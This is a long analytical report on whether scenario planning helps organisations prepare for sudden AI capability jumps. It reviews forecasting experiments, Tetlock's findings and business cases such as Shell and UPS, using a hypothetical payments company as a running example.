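# Does organisational scenario planning improve readiness for sudden AI capability jumps?

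## What scenario planning is and what readiness for a capability jump means

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when the future is uncertain. An organisation develops a small set of contrasting, plausible futures and uses them to test the decisions it is considering, or to find better ones. Companies, armed forces and governments have used it for decades, mostly for changes that unfold over ten years or more. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a different challenge, because an AI model can gain an ability that matters to a bank or a ministry in less time than either needs to approve a budget. Whether scenario planning helps organisations prepare for such sudden changes depends on how scenario planning and readiness are defined.

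The French government, the American research institute RAND and the US military took up scenario planning in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*). At RAND, Herman Kahn wrote stories about the future as if people living in it had written them. In France, Gaston Berger used scenarios to describe futures that public policy should aim for. Shell's work on oil prices before the shock of 1973 made the method famous, and techniques multiplied. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, sort them into three schools. According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), there are more than two dozen techniques, yet most practitioners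 know only one, the two-axis matrix associated with Shell and the consultancy Global Business Network.

### Scenarios, forecasts, plans, exercises and games

Suppose a company processes card payments for a mid-sized country and fixes security flaws in its software once a month. Its managers have noticed that AI models are getting better at finding such flaws and writing code to exploit them.

A forecaster would give these managers a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that within two years a model anyone can download will turn a newly published flaw into a working attack in under a day. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether a faster repair team would reduce the harm. Decision-makers have underused forecasts partly for this reason, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models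 largely drafted and the researchers then checked. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British Government Office for Science, adds that most forecasting models project past trends and assume that the system as a whole will keep working the same way. High, medium and low estimates of next year's attacks all assume the same attackers, suppliers and law, so they are not three scenarios. A scenario might instead suppose that AI developers keep their strongest models to themselves, so that neither the company nor its attackers can buy them.

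A contingency plan starts from one event and sets out what to do about it. For example, if an intruder reaches the clearing system, the duty manager cuts the link to the banks and switches to the backup. A company can have such a plan without doing scenario planning, as many companies with a fire plan do, and it can also imagine several futures without writing a contingency plan. Bain's *Management Tools* treats the two as a single tool, understandably, because one often leads to the other.

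In a tabletop exercise, a company's security chief, its lawyer and a central bank official might hear that attackers have broken into the company's systems, then talk through what each of them would do. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes a basic form, in which the emergency stays as first described, from an advanced one, in which a facilitator feeds in scripted messages and the players' decisions carry forward into the rest of the exercise. Both forms involve only discussion. For hands-on practice, FEMA has drills, in which staff carry out one function, and larger exercises that involve whole organisations.

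A war game adds an opposing team, which plays the attackers and looks for another way in when the company closes one. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) does not adopt NATO's definition, a rule-based simulation of a military operation, because it leaves out the players' decisions. In the ministry's own definition, those decisions shape events and are shaped by them. Peter Perla's 1990 definition, which the US Naval Postgraduate School quotes, also requires players on opposing sides and excludes the movement of real forces. But *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from the British Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, uses "wargaming" for a spectrum that includes facilitated discussions, tabletop exercises and full adversarial games. Evidence that "wargaming works" may therefore come from an event with no adversary.

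The word "scenario" adds to the confusion. In an exercise or game it usually means the single story from which the players start, whereas in scenario planning it means one of several possible futures. The value of scenario planning comes from comparing those futures.

### The two-axis procedure

The standard procedure begins with a decision, which GO-Science has planners write down as a "scoping question" with a boundary and a time frame. The payments company might ask whether to keep repairing its software monthly for the next two years or pay for something faster. GO-Science recommends a longer time frame, of at least five years and generally ten to twenty. But Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI laboratories, expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years. A twenty-year scenario could miss the whole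 period in which the company has to act. Anyone who uses the method for AI has to shorten the horizon, and practitioners' experience with long-range projects may not fully apply.

Next the participants list the driving forces, under headings such as political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. These might include shoppers' habits, the price of cyber insurance, a coming law on outages and the skill of AI models at writing attack code. The group plots each force on a chart by importance and certainty. The company should act now on forces that are important and fairly certain, without waiting for a scenario. If everyone agrees that models will keep getting better at finding flaws, for example, the company should already be using them on its own code. The group builds its scenarios from the forces that are important and uncertain, called "critical uncertainties".

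GO-Science recommends having at least ten of these to choose from. Participants restate each one as a line between two opposite outcomes, sort the lines into two independent groups (technological and social, for instance) and pick one from each. If the two lines are correlated, two of the four resulting futures will be implausible. For its two lines, the payments company picks how soon attackers get the strongest tools and whether AI developers warn critical firms before a release.

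Crossing the two lines gives four futures. The participants describe daily life in each and name it, avoiding giving the attractive name to the future they prefer. The company names each future after a train, which is freight if dangerous tools spread slowly or express if they spread fast, and timetabled if developers give warning or unlisted if they do not.

The organisation then tests its options against each future. In GO-Science's method, an option can be robust in a given future, need modification, or be redundant, meaning of no use. Participants must not change a future to make a favourite option work.

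| Future | Attackers get the tools | Developers warn | Monthly repairs | One-day repair team | Power to disconnect at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetabled Freight | after a year | yes | robust | redundant | robust |
| Unlisted Freight | after a year | no | modify | redundant | robust |
| Timetabled Express | within weeks | yes | modify | robust | robust |
| Unlisted Express | within weeks | no | redundant | modify | robust |

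A standing power to disconnect exposed systems is useful in every row and costs little, so the company can set it up straight away. Schoemaker and Phadnis call such measures "no regret" moves in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025). The one-day repair team is worth its salary bill only in the two Express futures. In Unlisted Express, it also needs its own way to find flaws, since nobody will point them out. Under GO-Science's rule, the company can keep this option as a contingency plan.

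The company needs to know when to use a plan it holds in reserve, so it chooses signposts, which are observations it agrees in advance to treat as evidence that a particular future is approaching. One might be an independent test in which a freely downloadable model writes a working attack within a day of a flaw's publication. Schoemaker and Phadnis compare a good indicator to a rain gauge high on a mountain, which gives advance warning of a flood in the valley below. *Scenario planning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways an exercise can prepare people. They can choose the right early indicators, notice them and act quickly, or they can rely on features that all the futures share. The power to disconnect is a safer choice than the repair team if the company doubts that it will notice the indicators, because only the repair team depends on them.

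### When an advance counts as a jump

A capability jump is an advance in what AI systems can do that arrives faster than an organisation can respond with its ordinary procedures. Whether an advance is a jump depends partly on the organisation. The same model release can be a jump for the payments company but routine for a software firm that repairs its code every night.

Steady AI progress can therefore affect an organisation as a sudden jump. Suppose attackers at first need 120 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack, AI halves this time every six months, and a company closes each flaw within 30 days. Attackers need 60 days after six months, 30 after a year and 15 after eighteen months. Throughout the first year the company closes every flaw in time, and its managers can show the board a clean record. Six months later, although the rate of progress hasn't changed, attackers have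 up to 15 days to exploit each new flaw before the company closes it.

Gradual improvement inside the laboratories also reaches everyone else in steps, because institutions look at AI only at intervals and new models are released in clusters. A board that reviews the danger every January sees twelve months of progress at once. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers, appeared in January 2025 and needed two interim updates that autumn because capabilities were advancing too fast for its annual cycle, according to Sarma and colleagues. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading laboratories each released a major new model.

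Readiness means having the people, authority, resources and procedures to respond before serious harm occurs. A payments company, for example, needs engineers on call, a named manager who may take the network offline without asking the board, money for overtime, and a sequence of steps that staff have practised. If any one of these is missing, the others may not be enough. A scenario exercise at one company does not slow AI development, so it can help only by giving the company earlier notice or a faster and better response.

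### Four links

For that to happen, the exercise has to change a judgement, the judgement has to change a decision, the decision has to build a response capability (a specific thing the organisation can do in a crisis), and that capability has to be available when the shock comes. At the payments company, the managers stop believing that monthly repairs are enough, the board funds a one-day team, the company hires and trains it, and the team closes a flaw before attackers reach it. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had, all four would happen about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24).

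Judgement is the easiest link to test. Researchers can randomly assign managers to work through scenarios or read an ordinary forecast, then compare how likely the managers think a fast attack is, how wide a range of outcomes they allow for, and which option they would choose. Finding no difference between the groups would count against the method, as would a change for the worse, such as managers becoming surer that the future they favour will arrive. Paul Schoemaker's 1995 article *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recalls how the US Secretary of War Newton Baker scoffed at the idea that aircraft could sink battleships. Scenarios should loosen that kind of certainty without making managers afraid of every new threat, which would be no improvement.

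Comparing minutes and budgets from before and after the exercise can help show whether it influenced decisions. An unchanged budget is evidence against an influence, although the board may have considered the scenarios seriously and found its existing plan sound. There is also evidence against an influence if the board had already made its decision and used the scenarios to justify it. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a large American transport company whose managers had spirited discussions about the future of electric trucks but held back from presenting their scenarios to the top executives because the stories felt too speculative. Whatever the managers had learned was therefore unlikely to change what the company did. They conclude that scenario planning on its own is seldom enough, an admission that carries some weight because Schoemaker founded a firm that specialises in it.

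The payments company may budget for a capability and still not have it. To find out, it would have to run a timed drill, preferably unannounced. If the repair takes four days, or nobody can reach the manager authorised to disconnect the network, the company lacks the capability, whatever the board voted. A tabletop exercise can expose gaps in the plan but cannot show whether the company can carry it out, because participants only talk about what they would do.

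The response is hardest to judge. Good evidence would be logs showing when staff used the capability, together with a credible account of what would have happened without it. The link fails if the team stood idle or arrived late, or if the shock called for something else, as when attackers bribe an insider instead of exploiting a software flaw. A changed judgement might also improve the response directly, even if the company had built nothing new. Schoemaker and Phadnis write of a "memory of the future", meaning that people who have already imagined an event recognise it sooner. Earlier recognition would be the sign of this effect, but it could not make up for the lack of a repair team.

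### Why outcomes alone prove little

Serious shocks are too rare for researchers to skip the links and simply compare how well organisations with and without scenario planning come through them. Suppose that one payments company in ten suffers a grave AI-assisted attack in a given five years. A researcher who follows twenty companies that use scenarios and twenty that do not can expect about two attacks in each group over that period, far too few for a comparison. A company that escapes may also have simply been lucky, and one that suffers badly might have suffered worse without its preparations.

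Organisations also choose whether to plan, which can bias comparisons between those that do and those that don't. A company that can spare its senior staff for scenario workshops probably has money, slack and attentive leaders, all of which help in a crisis even without planning. A company may also start scenario planning because it is already in trouble, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A fair comparison would need similar organisations, facing similar shocks, that differ mainly in whether they planned, and such pairs seldom exist.

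The case for scenario planning often rests on stories told in hindsight. The 1995 article in MIT Sloan Management Review lists companies that were caught out by change, including General Motors and IBM, and suggests that scenarios would have helped. That may be right, but the list doesn't show how often companies that did use scenarios were caught out too. Shell, the most celebrated user of the method, did not foresee the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, as Schoemaker and Phadnis acknowledge. GO-Science admits that the benefits are often new ideas or bad ideas avoided, and that it is hard to prove afterwards that the exercise produced them.

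Scenario planning varies widely in practice. The UK Government's *Scenarios*, a worksheet for facilitators, allots fifteen minutes to each future and three hours and twenty minutes to the whole workshop. A two-hour session on driving forces comes before the workshop and up to two hours of testing options follow it, so an organisation can complete the procedure in little more than seven hours. Another may spend years on it, and both will report that they use scenario planning. Chermack and colleagues, all specialists in the field, note the lack of standard criteria for the quality of scenarios. They also credit the method with "proven advantages", which is too strong if the method is, as they say in the same sentence, "somewhat elusive to define and measure".

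Testing each link separately avoids part of the problem. Researchers can run experiments on managers' judgement without waiting for a disaster, and they can use the files to find out when a budget decision was made. The payments company can learn from a failed drill this month that a repair it expected to take one day actually takes four.

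## How scenarios change people's judgement: the experiments

A scenario workshop might make the managers of the payments company doubt that monthly repairs are enough, or make them more confident that they are. Researchers have seldom checked which happens. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three experiments in the literature on how scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students as subjects. They ran three more with people who plan American ports, roads and railways or whose work depends on them.

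### Transport experts and real investments

Each experiment was a one-day workshop, held at a state department of transportation, an ocean port or a federal transport agency. The hosts were deciding what to build for the next 30 years. They hand-picked the participants, who included owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners, and told them their advice would feed into the agency's plans. This made the studies more realistic than a classroom exercise, but it ruled out a control group.

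At the state department and the port, the experts answered a questionnaire a few days beforehand, saying whether the agency should make each proposed investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of planners, shippers and carriers in every group. On the day, each group watched a video about its future and discussed what the region would need. The experts divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that future, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, the groups presented their results to one another, compared the investments across all the futures and answered the questionnaire a third time.

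At the port, 198 of 285 judgements (69.5%) changed between the first questionnaire and the last. A judgement counted as changed if the expert switched between yes and no, or gave the same answer with more or less confidence. Mean confidence, on a scale from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty), barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. At the state department, 189 of 343 judgements (55.1%) changed, and recommendations to invest fell from 274 to 249, but overall confidence again did not shift significantly. Some experts became more confident and others less, and these changes cancelled out. Neither workshop supports the idea that scenarios make overconfident managers less confident.

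When experts changed their judgements, they tended to move in the direction the scenario favoured. After the port's experts had worked through only their own scenario, 62.9% of the changed judgements about investments useful in that scenario had become more favourable, compared with 47.2% of all changed judgements. For wasteful investments, 68.6% had become less favourable, compared with 52.8% overall. About a third of the changes in these two groups still went against the scenario. The measure is slightly circular, because each expert's own points and vetoes helped decide whether an investment counted as useful. A morning's talk with colleagues may also have changed opinions as much as the scenario did.

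The lack of a control group matters most for the share of judgements that changed. People who answer the same questions twice in a week seldom give identical answers. The port's questionnaire also had seven levels of confidence, compared with four in the state's, so it picked up smaller changes. Some of the port's 198 judgements would therefore have changed without any scenarios, and nobody knows how many. But random variation would not make the changes follow the scenario.

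Experts were least likely to change the judgements they were most certain about. At the state department, one scenario changed 36.3% of the judgements that experts first made with the highest confidence, compared with about seven in ten of the rest. At the port, the figures were 36.5% for judgements that started out as certain and 71.3% for all judgements. This is partly because an expert who is already certain that the answer is yes can't move any further towards yes. But Phadnis and colleagues suggest that people may also discount a scenario that contradicts the future they expect.

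The federal workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Its 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The options ranged from carrying out specific projects, the least flexible, to allocating money to that kind of infrastructure without choosing specific projects, the most flexible.

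| Investment strategy | Recommendations before the workshop | Recommendations after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (specific projects, least flexible) | 229 | 176 |
| 2 | 53 | 54 |
| 3 | 43 | 81 |
| 4 (allocated funds, most flexible) | 26 | 40 |

Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65.2% of the 351 recommendations to 50.1%, and most of the gain went to the third strategy. This is the most encouraging result in the three studies for an organisation that doesn't know when a capability jump will come or what form it will take, but it is not strong. The questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, so experts who had just spent a day on uncertainty could guess which answer the exercise was meant to favour. The 351 recommendations also came from only 27 people, which makes them weaker evidence than 351 independent judgements would be. Half the recommendations still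 favoured specific projects afterwards. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the poor state of American infrastructure made building seem urgent in any future, or that scenarios have only a limited power to nudge people's judgement.

### Why the experiments disagree about confidence

Earlier experiments had found that scenarios could either lower or raise people's confidence in their estimates. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students estimate ranges for figures such as profit margin or market share, for a strategic issue of their own choosing. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 people read one scenario, two or none, then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario felt more confident in their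 forecasts than those who read none. Reading a second, conflicting scenario did not reduce their confidence.

The studies' designs may explain some of this. Schoemaker, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question for longer. Kuhn and Sniezek's subjects were psychology undergraduates, who presumably knew much less about murder rates than the MBA students knew about their own strategic issues. A scenario may make people who know little about a subject surer by giving them their first reasons for any forecast, but lead people who know it well to question the reasons they already have.

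The teams also measured confidence differently. Suppose a manager at the payments company expects between 10 and 20 serious attacks next year. After reading two scenarios, she widens her range to between 5 and 40 but feels surer of it, because she now has a story to explain each end. Her confidence has fallen by Schoemaker's measure, which uses the width of the range, but risen by Kuhn and Sniezek's, which uses her own rating. Kuhn and Sniezek drew this distinction themselves, between confidence and what they called subjective uncertainty, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect subjective uncertainty.

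Seeing opposite futures side by side can distort how people judge each one. In two experiments on product sales and a stock market index, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) compared people who had read only a best-case or a worst-case scenario with people who had read both. Those who read both made more extreme forecasts for each scenario and were more confident in them. The two-axis procedure could have the same effect, because it deliberately sets contrasting futures next to each other. At the payments company, managers who have just imagined dangerous tools spreading fast may think a future in which the tools spread slowly is safer than it is, and may wrongly rate monthly repairs as "robust". A sensible precaution is to have separate groups judge each future before anyone compares them, as the transport workshops did.

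Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, got a more favourable result when they tested framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A manager who approves a repair plan that "stops 90% of attacks" but rejects one that "lets 10% through" shows this bias. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did. The framing result is compatible with all the findings on confidence, since someone can avoid being swayed by wording and still be too sure of a forecast. The evidence on decision quality is weaker because, as Phadnis and colleagues note, the students reported the quality of their own decisions.

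### How detail makes a future seem more likely

Schoemaker argues that scenarios help by using one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, overconfidence. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed event more probable than a simpler event that includes it. "Attackers bribe an engineer and shut down the clearing system" can seem more likely than "attackers shut down the clearing system", although every case of the first is also a case of the second. A detailed story may therefore persuade an overconfident manager to take a neglected danger seriously. But the two biases may not be equally strong, so the manager may end up overestimating the danger.

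The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises can change people's judgement. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports nearly twenty years of forecasts by political experts, some of whom also did scenario exercises. One exercise asked whether Canada would break up, while Quebec's separatists were seeking independence. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock divided the question into many branches, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. The experts' probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should, when they answered the simple question, but the total averaged 1.58 when they gave a probability to every branch. In this exercise and another on Japan's economy, the experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, according to the economics website Econlib (2006).

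The payments company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a serious attack in the next two years at 20%, and the chance of none at 80%. A facilitator asks her to split the chance of an attack by main cause. She gives 15% to an unrepaired flaw, 15% to a compromised supplier, 10% to a bribed insider and 10% to stolen passwords. Each figure looks modest, but they add up to 50%. She then splits the chance of no attack by main reason, giving 40% to attackers preferring easier targets, 35% to developers keeping the strongest tools to themselves and 25% to police breaking up the gangs. These add up to 100%, bringing her total to 150%.

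She can repair the arithmetic by dividing every figure by 1.5. The probabilities then add up to 100%, but the chance of an attack has risen from 20% to 33% even though she has learned nothing new about the attackers. The result also depends on how the facilitator splits the question. If he had split only the attack and left the chance of no attack at 80%, the total would have been 130%, and the corrected chance of an attack would have been 38%.

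This kind of correction did not help Tetlock's experts either. He distinguished "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes normally made better forecasts, but they were more willing to take each new branch seriously, and their probabilities added up to 2.09. Collins reports that after they adjusted these to add up to one, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. Econlib adds that foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, while hedgehogs were protected by their dogmatic dismissal of odd possibilities.

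In the transport workshops, too, the people with the firmest views changed them least. Scenarios seem to have the most effect on people who were already willing to consider other futures. A workshop could therefore unsettle the views of a company's best judges without changing the mind of its most stubborn executive.

Collins thinks these results should also concern advocates of pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. The concern is reasonable, because these stories can be as vivid as Tetlock's branches. But Tetlock's experts went wrong when they attached a probability to each branch, and a pre-mortem doesn't require probabilities. A team that lists possible causes of failure and fixes those that are easy to fix runs little risk. If it uses the length or vividness of the list to estimate how likely failure is, it will probably overestimate.

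### Scenario training and real outcomes

Tetlock later helped to test whether people could learn to imagine more futures without making this mistake. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment he and his colleagues ran during a forecasting contest sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. In the contest's first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, they randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think up new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees, and it warned them against giving separate outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average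 several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

The researchers judged the forecasts by their Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If no grave attack comes, the manager's original estimate of 20% scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, while her inflated estimate of 33% scores 0.22. If an attack does come, the original scores 1.28 and the inflated one 0.89. On average, the inflated estimate does better only if the true chance is above about 27%, the midpoint between the two, so inflation improves a forecast only when the original estimate was much too low.

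Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, but less accurate than those with probability training. Scenario training helped most soon after a question opened. Among people working in teams, first-week forecasts had an average score (lower is better) of 0.42 without training, 0.36 with scenario training and 0.35 with probability training. In the last week the scores were 0.22, 0.24 and 0.19, so scenario training no longer helped. Perhaps imagining alternatives is most useful while there is little news to go on. The result is encouraging, but this training taught people how to think and warned them about Tetlock's error. Most scenario workshops have participants develop stories about a few futures and include no such lesson.

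In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that giving people ready-made scenarios made their forecasts less accurate. They asked 68 business students to forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets from a chart of the previous twenty weeks. The researchers had generated the figures as random variation around a constant 125 units, so they knew the right answer. Students who saw only the charts missed it by 16.9 units on average. Those who also read mild best-case and worst-case scenarios for each product missed by 24.3, and those who read stronger versions missed by 23.4. A commercial forecasting program missed by 10.7.

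The students seem to have believed whichever of the two opposing scenarios agreed with the latest week's figure, so the scenarios did not balance each other as they should have. If demand had just been above average, the best case seemed to be coming true, and the students discounted the worst case. The scenarios did not correct overconfidence either. In all three groups, nearly everyone underestimated how much demand could vary, and those who read scenarios did so about as badly as the rest.

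This was a harsh test, because underlying demand never changed and the scenarios contained no useful information. Scenario planning is for situations in which the past is a poor guide, such as a capability jump. But organisations spend most of their time waiting for a jump, and the students' mistake could do harm during the wait. Schoemaker and Phadnis hope that people who have imagined an event will recognise it sooner, but these students thought they recognised futures that weren't arriving. At the payments company, managers who have rehearsed a future of fast-spreading attack tools could mistake one bad month for its beginning.

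### If prediction is not the aim

Defenders of scenario planning can reply that much of this evidence is beside the point, since scenarios are not forecasts. Phadnis and colleagues quote a description of the use of scenarios at Shell as "changing minds, not making plans". On this view, a scenario succeeds if it makes a manager consider something she had ignored, regardless of how her probability estimates change. The reply is strong against Tetlock's experiment, because he asked for a probability for every branch, whereas the two-axis procedure doesn't require any.

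Researchers have also tested whether scenarios improve decisions. Goodwin and colleagues' students also had to divide a production capacity of 750 units among the six products. The students with scenarios chose plans further from the best one than the students without them, because their forecasts were worse. Meissner and Wulf's students thought that scenarios had improved their decisions. Goodwin and colleagues' measure is better because they could compare their students' choices with a known optimum, but it covers a routine weekly decision rather than a strategic one.

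Probabilities affect decisions even when nobody writes them down. Suppose the one-day repair team would cost the payments company 2.5 million over two years and would prevent a loss of 10 million if a grave attack came. The team is worth its cost if the chance of an attack is above 25%. A manager who believes the chance is 20% should turn it down, but she should approve it if her belief drifts up to 33%. Feeling more alarmed is enough to change her vote, even if she never states a number. By contrast, if the power to disconnect exposed systems costs 50,000 to set up and would prevent the same loss, it is worth having at any chance above 0.5%, so she should approve it whether she believes 20% or 33%.

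The defenders are therefore right about measures that are cheap and useful in almost any future. A workshop that draws attention to one of these helps, even if it leaves everyone too worried. Deciding on expensive measures requires a reasonable estimate of how likely the danger is, and the experiments give no reason to trust people's estimates more after a scenario exercise than before it. Deciding how much to favour flexibility, as the federal experts came to do, requires such an estimate too. Keeping options open is valuable when the future is uncertain, but an agency that holds its money back may build a needed port too late.

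Even a sound change of mind may not last until the organisation makes its decision. Phadnis and colleagues gave their last questionnaire on the day of the workshop, and they list how long the effect lasts as a question for future research. Mellers and colleagues followed their forecasters for months after the training, but dropped scenario training after the first year because probability training had worked better.

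*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) studied a longer process, a series of workshops over about four months at four organisations. The 42 participants rated their organisation's agility at the start of the first workshop and the end of the last, and the ratings did not change significantly. With so few people and no control group, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and the ratings were only opinions about how fast an organisation would respond. The study also ended with the final workshop, so it did not test whether any effect lasted. The payments company's board might not vote on the repair team until six months later, when its managers may have gone back to believing that monthly repairs are enough.

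## Whether scenario planning changes business decisions and results

The payments company benefits from its managers' second thoughts only if they change how the board votes. Experiments seldom follow participants as far as such a decision, so the evidence on decisions comes mainly from case studies. These are often written by people who took part in the events as planners, consultants or employees.

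### Shell before and after the oil shock

In the popular account, Shell's planners foresaw the 1973 oil shock, its managers were ready for it, and the company overtook its rivals. Paltschik (2023) writes that Shell rose from seventh to second place among the "seven sisters", the largest Western oil companies, and to first in profitability. Millett (2013) recalls in *Four decades of business scenarios* that Shell's success made scenarios look like a chance to bet on the future before it happened.

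Schoemaker and Phadnis give a different account of the case, which they present as one they know first-hand. Around 1970, a small group of planners in London wrote Shell's first global energy scenarios. One scenario included a tripling of oil prices like the one that followed the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. But the planners had involved too few senior leaders, and the company ignored their work.

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's planners, thought that unless they changed how decision-makers pictured the world, "our scenarios would be like water on a stone" (quoted in The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*). *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, a research review by Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), draws on Wack's 1985 account to describe what changed after several failed attempts to influence the company. The planners took the scenarios to the line managers who ran Shell's businesses,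 asked them how they would react to each future, and fitted the scenarios to their deepest concerns.

These accounts make the popular version unlikely. According to Paltschik, Shell was already in second place by the time of the crisis, so it cannot have got there by handling the crisis well. Scenarios written around 1970 can hardly have caused the rise either, because oilfields, refineries and tankers take years to build.

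Shell's sale of surplus oil in 1981 is better evidence. After Iran and Iraq went to war, other oil companies stockpiled oil, but Shell sold its surplus before a glut developed and prices collapsed. This suggests that Shell's managers saw the market differently from their rivals. It also fits Schoemaker and Phadnis's view that Shell's later scenarios, which senior leaders did more to shape, had a far deeper effect, even if they were perhaps less farsighted. Still, a good trader might have made the same sale without scenarios. Shell also had to train its staff and redesign its whole planning system before the method became established, and the payments company could not finish such a reform between AI releases.

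Many of the people who have written about Shell's scenarios also worked there. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) credits the scenarios with "a huge influence" on how businesses and governments plan. Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers was a senior executive. Two of the three economists who wrote *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) were on the company's staff at the time. Insiders know details that others don't, but they may also remember the scenarios that came true better than those that did not. The number of organisations that copied Shell is also weak evidence of whether Shell made better decisions.

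### Decisions that managers credit to scenarios

In 2001 the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of more than 3,500 American shops, to add to its network of large sorting hubs. Its senior managers had considered four scenarios when forming their strategy. One of these, "Brave New World", described a deregulated, globalised market very different from UPS's market at the time. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, this scenario convinced them to invest in shops.

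The UPS case is more useful than most because it connects a particular scenario to a particular purchase. But if one of the four scenarios settled the decision, the managers were using it much like a forecast. The two-axis procedure would have them also ask how the shops would do in the other three. Even if the scenario changed the decision, judging whether the purchase was a good one would require comparing what the shops earned with what UPS could have earned by spending the money on something else.

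The same article describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers worked through scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth, and reduced their dependence on it. When Enron suddenly went bankrupt in 2001, the credit union survived. All four links seem to hold here. The managers did not need to foresee the bankruptcy, because their measures against slow growth also protected the credit union from Enron's collapse. That is encouraging for anyone preparing for AI advances whose exact form nobody can predict.

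However, this account was also written in hindsight, and a credit union that used scenarios and failed would probably not have become an example. MIT Sloan Management Review itself calls such cases anecdotal.

Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical producer, which they call Alchemy, that tested its supply chain strategy for the Asia-Pacific region against four scenarios in about 2011. The company gave priority to projects that would succeed in several of them. A later check found that by mid-2014 those projects had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending projects that suited only one scenario. Alchemy's choices still followed the exercise's findings three years later, which is fair evidence that the exercise affected its decisions. The results are weaker evidence that the findings were right, because projects tend to advance more smoothly when a company favours them.

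By contrast, planners at an American city's water utility developed varied scenarios of supply and demand, but most of the operational managers who received them did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another round ten years later to support the utility's goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, few colleagues were interested. The first exercise had failed to change decisions and may have made a second one harder to start.

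### Managers who already feared the future

Scenario planning can fail even when managers take the danger seriously. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) ran a scenario exercise with the senior managers of a large corporation they called Beta Co, whose strategy was failing. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compared that exercise with one that went well at a Scottish whisky bottler, called ABC Co. Before each exercise, researchers had interviewed nine managers at Beta and six at ABC, using the same seven questions.

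Beta's managers knew the company was in trouble. One said it would not exist in ten years if it went on as it was, but that the decision belonged to the board. Another saw no real rush to adapt. The scenarios then showed that new technologies would eventually replace Beta's main product. The managers looked for alternatives, found none that would work in all the scenarios, and kept their existing strategy. Wright and colleagues think the exercise only made a painful situation more painful for them.

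They explain the failure with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann about people who see serious risks both in changing course and in continuing as they are. Such people search carefully for a better option only if they believe that one exists and that they have time to find it. If they see no hope of one, they put off the decision, pass it to someone else or exaggerate the advantages of what they are already doing. If they have hope but too little time, they become highly stressed and search badly.

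ABC's managers were calmer, and their main aim was to bottle 25% more whisky. Over three workshops they came to see that distributors were gaining power over the industry. They also saw that the flexibility they were proud of was costing them money, because they paid for large stocks of empty bottles and labels and rearranged production whenever a customer ordered at short notice. They asked their parent group's board for more control, and ABC went from being an independent bottler to managing the whole group's supply chain. The director of whisky operations confirmed the change in an interview about 18 months later.

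Wright and colleagues sorted quotations from the interviews by what they revealed about each team's attitude before its exercise.

| What the quotation expressed | Beta Co | ABC Co |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the current strategy is a serious risk | 12% | 23% |
| Keeping the current strategy is not a serious risk | 0% | 40% |
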